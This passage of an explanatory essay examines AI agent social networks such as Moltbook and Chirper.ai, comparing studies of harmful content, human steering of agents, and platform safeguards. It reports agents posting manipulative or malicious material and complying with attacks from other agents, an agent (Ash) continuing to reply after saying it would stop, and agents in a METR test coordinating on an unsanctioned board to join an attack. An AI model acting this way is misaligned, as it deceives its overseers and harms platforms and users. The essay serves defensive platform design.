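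The two studies define separation differently. Larooij and Törnberg counted follow links between political groups, while Pisani and colleagues measured how much the audiences of prominent accounts overlapped. The Italian model has the advantage that Pisani and colleagues could compare it with real data. Its monthly estimates of segregation had a moderate correlation (0.61) with the actual values. But the chronological feed was simulated. In an experiment they cite on Facebook and Instagram, a real chronological feed reduced engagement and had no detectable effect on users' polarisation.

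The objection is weaker for agent-only communities, where the users really are language models. Even there, a simulation with one model and short memories would leave out much of what makes Moltbook's agents differ.

### Rewarding something other than attention

An agent can answer questions without knowing how popular its last answer was. The tool that fetches posts can remove vote and follower counts before the text reaches the model, while keeping the replies, which may contain corrections. The operator should still look at the votes, since repeated downvotes may mean the agent is unwelcome.

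There is little evidence that hiding votes would improve accuracy. Larooij and Törnberg's network barely changed when they hid counts of other users' popularity, but they did not test hiding writers' own scores from them. If most agents ignore votes, as the shuffled test suggests, the benefit may be small. But hiding votes takes almost no effort, and an operator can also delete notes about which posts were popular.

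It is better to reward agents for help that has been verified. The gardening agent could earn credit when the person who asked a question reports that the answer worked, or when a checker confirms the agent's claim against a reliable source. The agent shouldn't choose the measure itself. AI Village's agents replaced recipients' approval with proof that their emails had been sent.

A checker does not need to examine every post if the penalty for exaggeration is large enough. In the earlier example, exaggerated posts earned 55 likes and accurate ones 45. Suppose a checker examines one post in ten, always recognises exaggeration, and cancels the likes of any exaggerated post it finds. The average reward for exaggerating falls to 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, which is still more than 45. An extra penalty of more than 45 likes for each exaggerated post caught would bring the average below the reward for accurate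 posts. A checker that misses some exaggerations would need a larger penalty or more frequent checks.

El and Zou propose using automated checks during training to suppress bad behaviour, but they did not test this, and they warn that no single check can catch everything. A model penalised only for inventing numbers might learn to mislead through its wording instead. Developers should therefore test the final model with a check that was not used in training.

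Platforms can place verified material higher in users' feeds. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,835 simulated users and feeds of 40 posts. In ordinary feeds, 1.1% of users' actions involved posts from reliable news outlets. Adding two such posts at random positions raised the share to 7.6%, and placing the two near the top raised it to 40.8%.

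The team compared the effect of added posts with results from a study of real people, and the two pointed in the same direction. It did not make this comparison for the effect of position, which was much larger. GPT-4o-mini read each whole feed at once, and it may favour the first items more than a person scrolling on a phone would. The experiment measured likes, comments, reposts and follows, but not whether anyone became better informed.

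Ranking should also avoid amplifying agents' votes for each other. If one operator runs 30 agents that all upvote each other, every post they make starts with 29 votes. A platform can ignore votes between agents with the same operator and count no more than one vote per operator on anyone else's post. On a forum shared by people and agents, it can rank posts by people's votes alone and display agents' votes separately. An agent-only community has no human votes, so it would have to rank posts chronologically or by verified quality.

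None of these experiments tested a ranking that leaves out agents' votes. The closest evidence comes from the simulated chronological feed, which spread attention more evenly but gave partisan users more influence. Leaving out agents' votes requires the platform to know which accounts are agents and who operates them, because an undisclosed agent's vote would count as a person's.

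## Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved community

Most of the measures described so far act on one agent at a time. If every operator used them, a community of agents might seem to need no further protection:

1. Each agent avoids doing harm.
2. The harm in a community is the sum of the harms that its agents do.
3. So the community is safe.

The second premise fails when harm depends on how many agents act. Each of the 40 or so emails that the researcher Jeff Sebo received in a week might have been harmless alone, but together they were a nuisance. The premise also fails if agents change each other, because an agent that passed every test alone may behave differently after a month among other agents. Even a truly considerate agent could allow for these effects only as far as it could observe them, and it can't see other agents' emails.

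The first premise fails more simply, whenever a platform lets anyone register an agent and one operator doesn't care how theirs behaves. This makes evidence from agent-only communities harder to interpret. Widespread abuse on a platform doesn't refute the second premise if badly behaved agents, or people, wrote it. Only trouble among agents that behave acceptably alone would count against that premise.

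### Influence and toxicity on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network like X on which every account is a language-model agent. Each agent starts with a written backstory, remembers its past posts and actions, and repeatedly chooses from a set of actions that includes posting, replying, searching and following. Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*.

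Agents tended to follow accounts that already posted about similar things, and connected agents then grew more alike. Their similarity rose about sixfold in a year, even among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Agents' posts also drifted away from their backstories.

Influence between agents would produce this pattern, but so would a general drift across all of them. Over the same period, the agents' posts became easier for a detector to recognise as machine-written, so agents that never interacted may also have grown more alike. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive rather than causal.

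Any influence may also have been small. Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an agent's posts favoured or opposed humans, a subject that sharply divided the agents. The model scored 80.1 out of 100 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, when it used only the agent's backstory, and 83.3 when it also used the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours. Some of this gain may not be due to influence, since neighbours often resembled each other from the start.

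An automatic toxicity detector flagged at least one post by 31% of the agents. Most toxic posts came from a large number of moderately toxic accounts, as on human networks, so banning the worst few accounts would leave most of the toxicity in place. Toxic agents also tended to follow each other, but less than toxic people do. On a scale where 0 means toxicity makes no difference to who follows whom and 1 means accounts follow only their own kind, the agents scored 0.06, while two human networks scored 0.13 and 0.15.

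Hashemi and Macy also tested a remedy on individual agents. They asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Agents that first had to consider the post's harmful effects were 43% less willing. However, the test measured only what the agents said they would do, which can differ from what they do. The OpenClaw agent Ash, for example, kept replying after saying it would stop.

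### How much of Moltbook's content was harmful

Three teams have measured harmful content on Moltbook with similar categories. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the first large measurement in *Humans welcome to observe*, which covers 44,411 posts from Moltbook's launch to 31 January. Two people labelled a sample of 381 posts. GPT-5.2 matched their labels 92% of the time, so the team used it to label the rest.

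*When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), examined 228,684 posts up to 13 February. *Form Without Function*, by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to 9 March and labelled about 2.5 million of them.

All three teams used "toxic" for insults and harassment, "manipulative" for pressure such as scare tactics or demands for obedience, and "malicious" for scams, theft of private data and similar abuse.

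| | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content labelled | Posts | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Total | 18.6% | 18.3% | 27.6% |

The 10a Labs total includes 0.2% of posts that its classifier called harmful without giving a type.

The risk depended heavily on the topic. Jiang and colleagues rated 93% of posts about technology as safe, but only 40% of political ones. Posts about tokens and trading were most often malicious, at 6.3%. But avoiding certain topics would not keep an agent safe, because 10a Labs found harmful posts in ordinary discussions of tools and automation. *No Agent's Land*, a commentary on the 10a Labs report, interprets this as a contest over whose commands agents will obey.

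The first measurement also depends on a single hour, from 16:00 to 17:00 UTC on 31 January, when two-thirds of posts were harmful. That hour accounts for 4,995 of the 8,244 harmful posts in the data, and without it the harmful share would be about 9% instead of 18.6%.

Jiang and colleagues compare such peaks to crowds in which people lose their individual judgement. They found that busier hours generally had more harmful posts, with a correlation of 0.77. But most of the quietest hours came in the first two days, before the site became famous, so harmful posts may have increased because the newcomers were different rather than because the crowd became more excitable.

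A single account may also explain much of the peak. It posted 4,535 near-identical messages built around the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans", although Moltbook's instructions allowed only one post every half hour. If the classifier marked those messages as harmful, that account alone wrote more than half of the harmful posts in the data.

### Why the measurements disagree

The first two totals almost match, but one team found mostly insults and the other mostly manipulation. Their categories also differed slightly. Jiang and colleagues had a separate level for "edgy" posts, such as boasts, which harm nobody, and their figure of 27% for posts with some risk includes these. 10a Labs had no such level, so its classifier had to label every boast harmless or harmful. When its experts checked about 400 posts, they disagreed with the classifier most often over manipulation, and 10a Labs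 warns that this category may include too much.

The higher total from Zerhoudi and colleagues probably comes from their classifier. They reused the posts that Jiang's team had labelled, but classified new items by a simpler method. They converted each item into numbers that represent its meaning, then gave it the label of the closest of 100 reference points, 20 for each level from safe to malicious. Malicious posts made up 1.4% of the labelled examples but supplied a fifth of the reference points, which could easily inflate their share. This method classified only 0.2% of political items as safe, compared with 40% in the analysis by Jiang's team. Later dates and the inclusion of comments can hardly explain so large a difference.

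Some of the difference comes from the dates. The token posts that flooded the site in February were repetitive but contained no insults, so they may have lowered the share of toxic posts in the later data.

A fourth, narrower study, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments up to 5 February for words and patterns typical of attempts to attack or manipulate other agents. It found them in 15,915 posts and comments, about 3% of the total, though the paper rounds this to 4%. The paper's more prominent figure, 28.7%, is the share of content that touches on safety at all, including discussions of ethics and advice on defending against attacks.

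The malicious share, about 1.5%, is the best supported of these figures. Two teams reached nearly the same number with different data, and a security expert checked the posts that 10a Labs had flagged. Even this small share matters to an operator, because an agent that reads 100 randomly chosen posts has about a 78% chance of encountering at least one that is malicious.

### How much of the activity came from people

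Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate human from agent activity. In the site's first days, its instructions told agents to check in every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time.

Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.5. Li took a value below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a value above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-prompted and 36.7% fell in between.

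Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, including a lobster-themed religion and manifestos against humanity. None of the six accounts looked autonomous. Three posted irregularly, one posted somewhat regularly, and two had posted too little to classify.

The labels mean little for accounts with few posts. An account with three posts has only two gaps between posts. If it posted at random times, its coefficient would fall below 0.5 about 35% of the time and above 1 about 29% of the time, so chance alone could produce a mix fairly similar to the one Li found.

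Software can also be irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts still posting in March. More than a quarter of all the gaps between their posts were shorter than one second, which is too fast for a person. Li's test can't distinguish a script that posts in bursts from a person at a keyboard, although such a script isn't an agent making its own choices either.

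Li's main supporting evidence comes from a 44-hour Moltbook outage caused by a security breach. Operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people first brought back the agents they were directing.

However, the outage makes an account's posting look irregular. An agent that posts every four hours, goes offline for 44 hours and then resumes has gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours, which give a coefficient above 1. Unless the calculation excluded the outage, the outage would have produced part of this result even if no human had prompted any agent.

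Other evidence of human control doesn't depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues found in *Agents in the Wild* that activity peaked during North American and European working hours. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so one operator probably ran all four. Li also cites the security company Wiz, which found in the exposed database that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents.

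The share of human activity is unknown, but it was clearly large enough to make the most dramatic posts poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. 10a Labs argues that its findings hold regardless, because a malicious instruction is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. That is right for an operator who wants to protect an agent, but the source matters for the argument about good agents. If people directed much of the abuse, it is mainly evidence against the first premise, because those operators never tried to run a well-behaved agent.

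### Whether the agents kept each other in line

A community might still be safe if its good agents restrained the bad ones. Manik and Wang found some reason to hope for this in a study of 39,026 Moltbook posts. They reported that 18.4% of the posts contained language urging agents to do something, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues' summary, toxic replies were rare, and Manik and Wang took this as a sign that the agents regulated themselves. But a polite reply doesn't restrain anyone, and a dangerous instruction that one agent ignores is still there for others to read.

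In *Agents in the Wild*, 7.5% of the replies to attacks were defensive, such as warnings or reports, while 4.9% complied. Another 17% discussed the attack as an interesting idea, which was the most common reaction apart from neutral replies. Posts containing attacks drew eight comments on average. If replies were independent, about 46% of posts with eight comments would have received at least one defensive reply, and about 33% would have received at least one that complied.

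Voting did little to discourage harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the ten accounts that produced the most harmful content collected 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. Agents almost never downvoted anything, and upvotes far outnumbered downvotes across the whole site, so the agents weren't singling out these accounts for approval.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that the agents developed governance, an economy and organised religion within three to five days. They detected these by keywords, but a post that mentions rules doesn't show that anyone follows them. A norm exists only if members expect certain conduct of each other and react when someone departs from it. That usually takes repeated contact, which was rare on Moltbook. In Zhang and colleagues' data, only 4.1% of interacting pairs of agents interacted in both directions. Zerhoudi and colleagues put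 the figure at 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. They also found that 91% of authors never commented in their own threads.

Chirper's agents seemed to influence each other over a year, but the test with shuffled scores showed no sign that votes changed what Moltbook's agents wrote. Both results make sense if influence takes time. Chirper's agents stayed connected to the same accounts for months. On Moltbook, 92.7% of the agents with at least five actions had been silent for more than two days when the data ended on 9 March. Weak influence limits the spread of bad habits, but it also keeps good ones from taking hold.

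These measurements all end by 9 March 2026, so they describe Moltbook's first six weeks and not its condition in late 2026. Its later agents may remember more, run on better models and interact differently.

### When the platform changed its instructions

Better evidence against the second premise comes from a change Moltbook made to a checklist that its agents regularly fetched and followed. On 5 February, the site began instructing them to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. No agent misbehaved by obeying, and each action was harmless on its own. But the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because the number of posts grew much faster than the number of replies. This harm was mild, and the checklist may not be its only cause, since the site was expanding quickly at the time.

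Communication can also help agents coordinate serious harm. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that agents in a security test had used an unsanctioned message board, and that many of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after several other changes to the site's instructions:

| Date | Change | Effect they measured | Reason for caution |
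|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | At most 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 | Comments were falling across the site |
| 14 February | No crypto promotion in the main forum | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day | Other posts there fell by about 79% too |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before each post, and looser rules on following | Spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% | Two changes happened at once |
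| About 1 March | "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day | Only four days of later data |

They conclude that hard limits worked and soft guidance didn't. The table only partly supports this. The March change was a sentence of advice, and it halved the number of posts, though agents read it at every check. After the February limit of three posts, new agents still averaged 3.6 on their first day, so some must have exceeded it.

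Limits in the instructions did not stop an operator who ignored them. From 31 January, the instructions allowed 100 comments a day. Five days later, the four accounts that Li identified posted more than 118,000 comments in one day, or almost 30,000 each. A limit is enforced only if the server rejects comments that exceed it.

### Measures for the whole population

Careful operators are still necessary, but some protections work only if the platform applies them to everyone. The first is a posting limit for each operator instead of each account. In one campaign that Zhang and colleagues describe, 136 accounts posted the same token message 2,411 times, or about 18 times each. Under Moltbook's stated limit of one post every half hour, those accounts could have finished in nine hours. If one operator ran them all and the limit applied to that operator, the campaign would have taken 50 days. Honest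 operators could divide their allowance among their agents as they liked.

To enforce this limit, the platform has to know which accounts have the same operator. Moltbook required an X account to verify each agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every X account was linked to only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had neither a custom profile picture nor a biography, and the typical one had no followers, so one person could have opened dozens of them. Signed keys tied to a known operator would be stronger evidence of who runs each agent. Personhood credentials would make extra identities harder to obtain, but would reduce privacy, as described earlier.

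Platforms also need to detect bursts. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Post counts alone can't identify spam, because honest agents often share a schedule. If 15,000 agents each post once every half hour, about 500 posts arrive per minute when the timing is random, but 15,000 can arrive at once if the agents all wake on the hour and half hour. The platform should spread out the wake times, then look for many similar messages or for accounts that repeatedly comment within seconds of each other. It can hold a suspicious burst until someone checks it, which does less damage than deletion if the detector is wrong.

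Stopping the ten worst accounts would not be enough, because they produced only about a fifth of the harmful content that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted. People have to make the difficult decisions about the rest, since agents' votes and warnings were so unreliable, but they can't read everything. At ten seconds each, the 688,418 items that the team classified as harmful would take more than 1,900 hours to read.

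10a Labs found about 200 malicious posts a day. A moderator who spent one minute on each could check a day's posts in less than three and a half hours. A language model can select these posts for review, but the moderator should also read a random sample of the posts it didn't select, to see what it missed. A volunteer forum that can't spare this time should admit fewer agents.

Using a variety of models is a weaker safeguard. If five models each ran a fifth of the agents and failed independently, a message that misled one model would affect only a fifth of the agents, but shared errors would reduce this benefit. A platform also can't easily verify which model an agent uses. Only 1.5% of Moltbook's agents named one in their profiles, and 89% of those named Claude, which is little evidence of what the other agents use. Platforms and the makers of agent software can at least avoid steering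 everyone towards the same default model.

Shared instructions create a similar weakness, because a faulty line in Moltbook's checklist could reach every active agent within half an hour. The platform could first send each change to a random 5% of agents and compare them with the rest, which would also measure the change's effect much better than a before-and-after comparison. But a small trial would have missed the problem with half-hourly checks, because the other 95% would still have had time to answer the extra posts. The platform should expand each trial in steps, watch the whole community as well as the agents in the trial, and be ready to restore the old instructions.
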